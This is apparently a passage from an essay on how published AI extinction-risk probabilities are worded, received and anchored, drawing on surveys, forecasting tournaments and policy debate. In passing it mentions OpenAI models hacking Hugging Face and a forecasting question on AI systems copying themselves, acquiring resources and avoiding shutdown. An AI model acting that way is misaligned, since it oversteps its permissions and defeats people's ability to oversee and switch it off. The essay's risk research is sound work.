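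A real incident may persuade people more than any estimate. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, and found it much more persuasive. Most participants hadn't heard about the hack, and many were horrified.

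The July and August groups contained different people, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, so this was not a controlled comparison. But the result is consistent with the AI Impacts poll, where expert opinion did poorly. Both messages relied on people trusting someone's judgement about the future, as does a probability from a named expert. The July participants supported six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" and government testing, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so some support for action doesn't depend on belief in the risk.

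### What 10% sounds like in words

Experiments on other subjects compare messages that differ only in how they express the probability. Much of this work concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, because it gives its probability terms official meanings. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

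Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities they conveyed. Readers gave answers much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern across 24 countries in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. In both studies, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentences included a numerical range next to the verbal phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". These experiments measure whether people understand a claim, which they must do before they can believe or reject it.

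If the same thing happens with AI, calling a small risk "very unlikely" would make it sound larger than the speaker meant, because readers would take the phrase to mean a probability closer to 50%. Giving a number would lower their estimates, so they would understand the speaker more accurately and be less frightened.

The choice of words may matter even more. On the IPCC's scale a 5% chance of extinction is "very unlikely" and Hinton's 10–20% is "unlikely", so someone could accurately report, without causing alarm, that a Nobel laureate thinks extinction unlikely. A campaigner could call the same probability "a real danger". Teigen and Brun showed in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999) that this kind of wording changes decisions. People were more willing to recommend a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help than when this was "quite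 uncertain", though they took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. The first phrase draws attention to the chance of success and the second to the chance of failure.

Whether a number makes people take a risk more seriously depends on the words it replaces. A figure of 10% would probably make people take AI risk more seriously than the word "unlikely" would. But it might worry them less than "this could kill us all", since listeners can take "could" to mean any probability.

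### Choosing with numbers

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports an experiment in which national security professionals read about risky decisions, with the chances given in either words or numbers. Those given numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Governments have long worried that exact probabilities might instead make officials reckless. Of all the experiments comparing numbers with words, this one comes closest to measuring how the kind of people who would have to deal with AI act, although the choices were hypothetical.

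The result applies only partly to AI. In a military scenario, it is fairly clear which option is risky. On AI, one official may think it risky to let companies continue development, and another may think it risky to hold them back while China continues. Numbers might make both officials more cautious without bringing them to agree. Greater interest in gathering information could lead officials to fund tests of AI systems or to delay a law until the evidence improves.

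Friedman and colleagues also found that putting their own probability estimates into numbers made people more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate to begin with. This finding applies more to people who produce p(doom) figures than to those who read them. Calibration training can reduce such overconfidence, but it offers no direct practice in forecasting an event that has never happened.

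People also tend to give more weight to a quality when it is the only one expressed as a number. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 people. Participants chose between options that each had a strength and a weakness, such as one employee more likely to be promoted and another more likely to stay. The researchers randomly varied which quality they gave as a number and which they described in words or pictures. People shifted towards the option that did better on the quality with the number. The researchers call this quantification fixation and attribute it partly to numbers being easier to compare. The effect appeared in choices that involved real money, including donations to charity.

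Suppose a minister reads that a new AI data centre will add £2 billion to the economy and may also contribute to serious long-term risks. The experiments suggest that she will favour the data centre more than if both effects had been described in words. They also suggest that she would favour it less if only the risk had a number. This seems the best experimental reason for people who worry about AI to use numbers, since the benefits of AI are usually quantified. But the participants in the experiments had little reason to doubt the figures they saw. A minister who thinks that p(doom) is made up can ignore it, and the £2 billion would then be the only figure affecting her decision.

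### Do numbers make a speaker more trustworthy?

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues found in *Preferences and reasons for communicating probabilistic information in verbal or numerical terms* (1993) that people generally like receiving probabilities as numbers but prefer to express their own in words. Similarly, interviewers ask AI experts for a p(doom), and some experts, like Christiano in September 2026, prefer to answer with a phrase. Both preferences make sense, because a listener wants something definite to use and a speaker wants an answer that is harder to prove wrong.

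Admitting uncertainty seems to hurt speakers less than they might think. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice and then forecast uncertain events. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mind advisers who gave a numerical probability or a range. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. This suggests that a speaker who is unsure would do better to say "I think there's a 10% chance" than "I don't know, but it worries me".

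*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Van der Bles and colleagues added uncertainty, as a range or in words, to facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. If this holds for AI, Ord could have printed "3% to 30%" instead of "one in ten" without losing much trust, and readers would have known better what he meant.

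But those facts were measured quantities, such as a change in temperature, and the range showed how precise the measurement was. A range around p(doom) shows how unsure one person is about their own opinion. Readers might find that more honest, or they might wonder why they should listen to an estimate as wide as 3% to 30%. Nobody seems to have tested which reaction is more common.

People also take a more precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it is more confident, and they prefer advice from people whose estimates are more precise (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, *Show Me the Numbers*, 2014). That is a good reason to round, as Carlsmith did when he rounded his 5.1%. The researchers' mean of 14.4% sounds like a measurement, but it is an average of their estimates.

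All of these studies are about trust in a source or its advice, which helps people to believe a claim. On most of the subjects they covered, people can also find out who was right. A sports fan has seen enough games to know roughly what a 70% favourite is. Someone who hears a 10% chance of extinction has no earlier cases to compare it with, and may borrow one from elsewhere. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) again makes the comparison with an aircraft, this time one of Boeing's. It suggests that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear such warnings as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment about probabilities. A number makes that comparison possible, since "a real danger" could also describe most planes and cars.

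### How high would the number have to be?

Hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, but people set a much higher threshold for risk when they think about what governments should do. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China how likely human extinction from any cause was within about a century, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority.

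| Group | Median estimate | Median needed for top priority |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, July 2022 | 5% | 30% |
| Chinese, February 2023 | 15% | 40% |
| Americans, March 2023, no training | 12% | 22% |
| Americans, March 2023, trained in expected value | 5% | 20% |

By these standards, Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Hinton's 10–20% would be too low to justify putting AI before everything else, so a campaigner who quotes them for that purpose would give a typical listener a reason to disagree. It makes sense that people would still refuse to board a plane with a similar chance of crashing, because refusing means missing a trip, while putting extinction first means putting hospitals and schools second.

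The same people didn't apply their own threshold consistently, though. In the 2022 American survey, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. Yet 71.4% set the probability required for this above their own estimate, which implies that it shouldn't be. At least 34% must have done both, because the two shares add up to 134%. When a different group ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

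Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities by changing the probability they required. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be to become the top priority, after first asking half of them the same question about the death of a city of a million people. The extra question cut the median probability required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, close to the estimates AI experts often give, but it hardly changed people's priorities. Their average preference for reducing extinction risk over five other issues, on a scale from −3 to +3, was 0.64 with the extra question and 0.54 without it, a difference well within chance.

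A longer lesson had no effect on priorities either. In another experiment with 568 Americans, some spent 10 to 15 minutes learning expected value reasoning, which means multiplying the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Most could apply it correctly in practice questions. Afterwards they gave extinction the same priority as people without the training, but their median estimate of its probability was lower, at 5% against 12%. Perhaps they had thought harder about what a percentage means. Campaigners who encourage people to reason in probabilities may make them less worried.

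These experiments are about all causes of extinction, and none of them compares a number with words. They are still the best evidence on how a probability might lead to action, because they changed how people thought about the numbers and measured their priorities. They did this in two different ways, and neither changed those priorities. Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be fairly fixed, but they can't rule out beliefs they didn't ask about, such as the view that helping those who are suffering now matters more.

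People responded in the same way to a message without any probability. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of people agreed with it and 26% disagreed. According to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common theme among those who disagreed, mentioned by 36% of them, was that other problems were more important, often climate change. A higher p(doom) might win over some of these people, but Coleman and colleagues' results suggest that many would still rank other problems higher.

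### When the forecast turns out wrong

Kokotajlo's critics used his later dates against him, so it matters whether giving a number helps or hurts a forecaster's credibility. In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019) gave people forecasts that an event was improbable, expressed in words such as "unlikely", as a single number or a range, or in a mixture of words and numbers. The participants then learned that the event had happened and judged the forecaster. Forecasters who had used numbers, whether a single figure or a range, kept most of their credibility.

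The likely reason is that "unlikely" sounds like a prediction that the event won't happen, while "20%" reminds people that it happens one time in five. The measure was the speaker's credibility, which affects whether people believe their next forecast.

Some predictions about AI resemble those in the experiment. Kokotajlo had given the speed-up of 2026 only about a 4% chance, and he probably lost less credibility by saying "4%" than he would have by calling it very unlikely. But his public embarrassment came from people thinking he had promised something that then didn't arrive, which Jenkins and colleagues' result doesn't directly cover. The result does hint that the trouble lay in the title *AI 2027*, which gave a year and no probability, so it sounded like a plain prediction. A reader who had seen "16% in 2027" would have had little reason to feel misled when 2027 began to look too early.

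The experiment hardly applies to extinction itself, because nobody would be left to judge the forecaster if it happened, and surviving for some years is very weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose that you find two experts equally believable, one who puts the risk over the next decade at 10% and one who puts it at 1%. Their survival probabilities are 90% and 99%, so if the decade passes safely, the probability that the first expert had the right figure falls from 50% to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%, and a fair judge would barely change their mind. Someone who remembers only that an expert warned of the end of the world would probably be harsher, though the same person may have been just as unfair in the expert's favor when the number first appeared.

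## Do published estimates pull other people's estimates towards them?

Seeing a number can pull people's later estimates towards it, even when the number is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists call this anchoring. If it happens with AI risk, someone who would have put p(doom) at 2% might say 6% after hearing Hinton's estimate of 10–20%, and a famous estimate could spread among people who never looked at the reasons for it.

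Scott Plous's *Anchoring and Adjustment*, a textbook chapter, describes the best-known version of the standard experiment, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked each participant whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was greater or less than the number it landed on, called the anchor. Then they asked for the exact percentage. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel land on 10 and 45% among people who saw it land on 65. A 55-point difference between the anchors therefore produced a 20-point difference between the median answers, about 36% as large. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon.

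Professionals also move their estimates towards numbers they are shown. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale let estate agents walk around a house in Tucson, Arizona, and gave them everything they would normally use to value it except the official appraisal of $135,000. The agents' information packets differed only in the listing price. Those who saw a price of $149,900 valued the house at $128,754 on average, and those who saw $119,900 valued it at $114,204. A $30,000 difference in the listing price moved their valuations by about $14,500, though only one agent in ten named the listing price among their three main considerations.

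A published p(doom) is more like a house's listing price than a number from a wheel of fortune. An expert's estimate is some evidence of how dangerous AI is, just as a listing price is some evidence of what a house is worth. Someone who raises their estimate from 2% to 6% after hearing Hinton's may be learning from him. The change is anchoring only if it is larger than his knowledge of the subject justifies, and its size doesn't show whether the person was anchored or learned something.

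### The chance of nuclear war

The closest precedent for AI risk is a study by Plous on nuclear war. Most earlier experiments had asked about things people hardly cared about, so he chose a subject most people had already thought about. Between January 1985 and May 1987, he gave versions of a survey to more than 2,000 people. One group first said whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was greater or less than 1%. Another group was asked the same about 90%, or 99% in one version. Both groups then gave their own best estimates. A third group gave estimates without first seeing any figure.

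In every version, people who had seen 1% gave lower estimates than the third group, and people who had seen 90% or 99% gave higher ones. The size of the effect didn't seem to depend on how familiar people were with nuclear issues or how much they worried about them.

Plous warned that campaigners can accidentally anchor people to the wrong number. In 1986 a newspaper columnist argued that even a defence that stopped 99% of the Soviet arsenal might not be good enough, which left readers with the idea that such a defence might be 99% effective. Similarly, people who hear that even a 1% chance of extinction from AI would be unacceptable may agree, but come away thinking that the risk is about 1%. The experts' 5% may have had the same effect in the AI Impacts poll.

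Absurd anchors can shift estimates as much as plausible ones. George Quattrone and his colleagues found this by asking questions such as whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees. If this holds for AI, Yampolskiy's 99.9% could raise a listener's estimate more than Hubinger's 10% does, even if the listener thinks 99.9% is silly. Plous suggests countering an extreme number by thinking of one that is equally extreme in the other direction. Lists of p(doom) figures often include both Yampolskiy's figure and LeCun's "below 0.01%". But a reader who starts at 5% is about 95 points from Yampolskiy and only 5 from LeCun, so the two may not cancel out.

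### What later experiments say

Anchoring has held up under the scrutiny that discredited many other findings in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person in the group with higher answers gives a higher answer than about 80% of the other group. The effect remains large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

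In the same meta-analysis, the effects were weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people saw it in passing without comparing it with anything. An interviewer who asks a guest whether they are above or below Hinton's 10–20% repeats the laboratory procedure almost exactly. Someone who scrolls past a headline about Hubinger's 10% doesn't make that comparison, so the headline probably affects them less.

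*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, directly varied the conditions and found that more extreme anchors had larger effects and less informative anchors had smaller ones. Putting the anchor and the estimate on separate pages made little or no difference. People who thought they knew more about a subject were less affected, which seems to conflict with Plous's finding about familiarity. Published estimates of AI risk come from experts, which should strengthen their effect, but many of the people who pay attention to them already feel well informed, which should weaken it.

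The precision of an estimate may also matter. Janiszewski and Uy (2008), in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*, report five studies in which people adjusted less from a precise anchor than from a round one. They suggest that a precise number makes people think in smaller steps. For example, someone who thinks an estimate is too high and takes three steps down might move in whole points from 10% to 7%, but in tenths of a point from 14.4% to 14.1%.

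FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Chandler repeated one of the five studies in 2023 and that the main claim held up. But the larger metastudy found that precision had little or no effect. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* describes five experiments, with 1,320 people, on negotiations over things such as houses, jewellery and cars. More precise opening prices pulled amateurs' counteroffers closer. With experts, extra precision helped only up to a point, after which they took it as a sign of incompetence unless the other side gave good reasons. A decimal point might therefore make a p(doom) figure influence the public's estimates more but make researchers trust it less. Most of the famous figures are round, so precision can't explain much of their influence.

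### One in how many?

The form in which people give an answer can move it much further than an ordinary anchor does, as Karger and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found in their experiment with the odds of being killed by lightning. They first surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. The median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then went back to the same sample and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", giving ten examples of probabilities that ranged from 1 in 2 for a coin toss to 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States.

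This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the percentage answers. If these answers were right, a given baby would be three times as likely to become president as AI would be to wipe out humanity this century.

The Forecasting Research Institute had changed two things at once, by giving examples of rare events and by using the "1 in X" form instead of percentages. The examples were anchors, and both medians ended up close to the one about the presidency. But the percentage scale also affects answers, because somebody who thinks an event is extremely unlikely will more naturally write 1% than 0.00001%. Readers who commented on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested separating the two causes by showing the same rare events as percentages,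 or by keeping the "1 in X" form but using common events, such as a die landing on five.

An older finding seems to point the other way. *1-in-X bias* reports experiments with 975 adults on the tendency to feel that a health risk of "1 in 12" is greater than one of "3 in 36", though the two are equal. The "1 in X" format could make a risk feel larger and still lead people to give such small estimates, if they choose a number to match a feeling. When 1 in 1,000 feels like a real danger, someone who wants to say "hardly any danger" has to pick a much larger X.

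An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, because most had settled views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect could shrink a lot and still matter. If it fell from a factor of almost a million to a factor of a thousand, an expert's 2% would still become 1 in 50,000. Many members of the general public probably have no settled estimate and make one up when asked, so a published figure can easily influence their answer.

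### Four months of argument

People with settled estimates behave very differently. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of various disasters. They exchanged forecasts and arguments, and the institute offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

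| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not materially move each other's estimates in four months of discussion. The gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war. If the experts' 3% estimate for AI had pulled the superforecasters as strongly as the wheel of fortune pulled Tversky and Kahneman's participants, the superforecasters' estimate would have risen from 0.38% to about 1.3%.

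Some participants blamed the format. One commented that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants also made their own forecasts before arguing about them, and one spent about 90 minutes on an initial forecast about pandemics. After that much work, people are probably anchored more strongly to their own number than to anyone else's.

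To find out whether better conversations would help, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a second project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 22 people chosen from opposite ends of the debate. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute's research director says in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and largely came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates barely converged.

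The institute also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds. The best of these was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. One was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if that happened, but they thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening.

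Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or some other terrible outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the worried group gave 40%.

The gap between experts and superforecasters also seems to reflect broader differences in outlook. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which means many of the experts came from a community where such risks were a familiar topic. Neither group has much reason to defer to the other because of past accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's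 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

These results count against strong anchoring among committed people. They are less informative about everyone else, because the institute chose 22 participants who disagreed with each other, and people who spend 100 hours on AI risk have opinions about it.

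### Newcomers move most

The Harvard event in March 2026 drew a more mixed audience. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Eighty-nine people answered the survey both before and after the event, choosing one of seven probability ranges for extinction or severe disempowerment.

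The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the effect look bigger than it was. The bands in the middle of the scale were 20 points wide, so the median could only jump by a whole band. The mean went from 50.5% to 56.9%. In all, 54 people stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
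|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started from similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. This matches the metastudy, in which people who felt they knew more changed their estimates less. However, the fall among the experts comes from just two people.

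*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* can't show that any of this was anchoring. The audience heard an hour of argument, and some may have felt they ought to give the answer the speaker wanted, even anonymously. Soares is also a co-author of the study. The book's title contains no number, but it makes the outcome sound nearly certain, which might work like a very high anchor. The survey's answer bands could also pull estimates upwards, because four of the seven began at 40% or higher, and people who thought the risk was 4% had to choose the same band as people who thought it was one in a billion.

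Field's survey of machine learning experts suggests one reason why informed people continue to disagree, although he did not ask for probabilities. The experts' answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that the talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw it as an agent that may resist control. The first group was also keener to build AGI soon.

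People who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But worried people also have more reason to read about safety, and the link was often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They were both very worried and very well read, so they could have produced a good part of the correlation.

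If someone's estimate rests on their overall view of what AI is, hearing another person's number is unlikely to change it much. Field's two clusters may partly explain why 100 hours of discussion had so little effect.

### Why so many figures are near 10%

Many of the best-known estimates are close to 10%, including those of Ord, Carlsmith, Hinton, Buterin and Hubinger, as well as the median in AI Impacts' latest survey. These people might have anchored on one another's estimates, reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, or preferred round numbers.

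The figures agree less than they seem to. The answers to that survey were spread widely around the median, and the well-known speakers had different events in mind. People who had the same evidence and interpreted it the same way would give a much lower probability to Hubinger's event, the death of every human within a decade, than to Ord's, an existential catastrophe within a century. Hubinger and Ord gave the same number, which is a point against shared evidence as the main explanation.

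A preference for round numbers explains much of the clustering at 10%. People who think in powers of ten, as Ord did, will say "10%" whether they are mildly worried, at 4%, or seriously worried, at 28%. Buterin's 12% is an exception.

There is less evidence for anchoring. The median answer to the general question in AI Impacts' surveys was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, so Ord's 10% didn't visibly raise researchers' estimates in the three years after his book came out, although many of them may never have heard of it. Language models also tend to answer 10%, but they learned from text that contains the human estimates, so their agreement adds no independent support.

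Hinton is the clearest case of someone moving their estimate towards other people's, since he deliberately lowered his own to take account of theirs. This is reasonable for him but creates a problem for his audience. Suppose that three experts privately believe 1%, 10% and 50%, and that each then adopts the average. All three will announce about 20%, and a reader who sees them agree will feel more confident in that figure, even though their private estimates differed by a factor of 50. If the reader then averages the published figures with others that had already taken them into account, the same few opinions are counted several times.

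In 2020 Michael Aird, a forum writer who posts as MichaelA, raised anchoring as a drawback of publishing estimates of existential risk. The problem is probably worst for newcomers, who have little else to go on, and for the few forecasters whose numbers everyone else starts from. Refusing to publish has a drawback too, because people who haven't seen a figure still anchor on something, as the lightning and presidency examples suggest. Publishing both an independent impression and an adjusted view, as Hinton did, avoids most of the double counting, but it doesn't help readers who see only one of the two numbers in a headline.

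A fairly cheap experiment could test whether people treat published estimates as evidence, anchor on them, or simply prefer round numbers. Researchers would show people a figure of 1%, 10% or 40%, chosen at random, and tell half of them that it came from an AI expert and the other half that a computer had picked it at random. If people moved only towards the expert's figure, they would be treating it as evidence. If they also moved towards the computer's figure, that would be anchoring. To detect rounding without asking for a number, the researchers could ask whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, first with 7 red balls in it and then with 14. If answers clustered at 10% when people named a number but spread out when they made these comparisons, that would point to a preference for round numbers.

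The effect of shared evidence is harder to test, because nobody can randomly assign what experts read over a career. The best available check is to record people's estimates privately, before they see anyone else's, and ask again after a major event such as the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face. Experts who rely on the same evidence should change their estimates in the same direction at about the same time, even if they have never heard of Ord's or Hinton's figures.

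## Are the estimates precise enough to deserve repeating?

It makes sense to move your p(doom) towards Hinton's only if his figure reflects something that he knows and you don't. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research, and that a scientist saying it didn't make it scientific. According to 凤凰网, Hinton replied soon afterwards in an interview with the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to know that something extremely serious could really happen. He said that if somebody told you a car had a 10% chance of rolling over, you wouldn't get in.

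Hinton has made similar disclaimers before. Fortune quotes him calling his 10–20% estimate a "wild guess" and saying that nearly all experts could agree that the chance of AI taking over is between 1% and 99%. He said on the BBC in September 2026, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, but that it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

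Hinton's comparison with the car still depends on the number. People accept some risk of a crash every day, but they would refuse to get into a car with a 10% chance of crashing and would probably hesitate at 1%. Hardly anyone would worry about one in a million. His argument therefore holds if his estimate is wrong by a factor of three, and perhaps ten, but not if it is wrong by a factor of 10,000. His critics doubt that anyone can estimate the risk even that precisely.

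### Where a probability could come from

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, his former doctoral student, made the fullest case against the figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They reissued the essay in October 2026 because p(doom) was influencing public debate and policy more than ever. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, you would ask for their evidence. People often forget to ask for evidence about AI, because most risk figures come from a tested method and they assume that p(doom) does too.

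The usual way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among a reference class of similar drivers, perhaps those who live in the same city. Choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be good enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps to estimate the chance that somebody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

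Narayanan and Kapoor admit that whether an event has precedents is a matter of degree. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could still be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can handle such events, but they think extinction by AI is much less like anything that has happened before.

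A forecaster can also work from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate roughly how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. This gives us a respectable estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that nobody has seen. We have no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters start from the computation in a human brain, as Cotra did, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this far shakier than those about asteroids. Such estimates are also about when powerful AI will arrive, not whether people will lose control of it.

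Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgement. Shendruk, writing for general readers in 2026, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everybody by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

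Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague feelings. When Lina Khan headed the US Federal Trade Commission, she presented herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousandth of that.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using the estimates in public policy, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panels. People can ignore a tipster's odds on a horse race, but a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, especially if the restrictions burden some people more than others, as a ban on companies releasing AI models openly would. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reject policies that make sense only if the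 risk is large and urgent, such as limits on AI development.

A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, then Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that limits on development are unnecessary, or that they are likely to increase the risk, as the essay also claims. Their best answer, in a footnote, is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. But evidence about forecasting can't settle that principle of political morality. Someone who thinks that AI companies are imposing a danger on everybody else will put the burden on the companies.

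### The same guess in words

Scott Alexander had already defended such numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a team of experts who study whether people can reach Mars by 2050 and conclude, without a formal model, that it is unlikely. Nobody would accuse them of making this up. But "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might cancel its programme at 5% and continue it at 25%. The team is guessing whether it gives a word or a number, but the word makes the guess harder for others to interpret.

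Alexander also denies that giving an exact probability means claiming exact knowledge. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that you know is biased, if you have no idea which way. You know much more about the fair coin, but the probability describes only how likely each outcome is. Likewise, the answer is "no" both to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does, but dozens of studies support the first answer, while the second rests on nobody having had a reason to suspect a link. Alexander says that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

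That works well in a conversation, but someone who reads "10%" in a headline can't ask what the speaker meant. So although Alexander is right about what speakers mean, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about how audiences understand the number.

His best evidence comes from Samotsvety, the forecasting group. When it gives a 17% chance to events such as the impeachment of an American president, about 17% of them happen. An oil trader who relied on its forecasts would do better over the years than one who guessed at random. Superforecasters' estimates are also slightly more accurate when they give figures such as 23% than when those figures are rounded to 20%. So people can estimate the chances of one-off events, and the precision of their estimates is sometimes justified.

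Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this. Shapira devoted an episode of his show Doom Debates, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), to their essay, but he missed this and accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how evidence should change degrees of belief. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person can have a probability for extinction by AI, but they deny that anyone has shown such an estimate to be any good.

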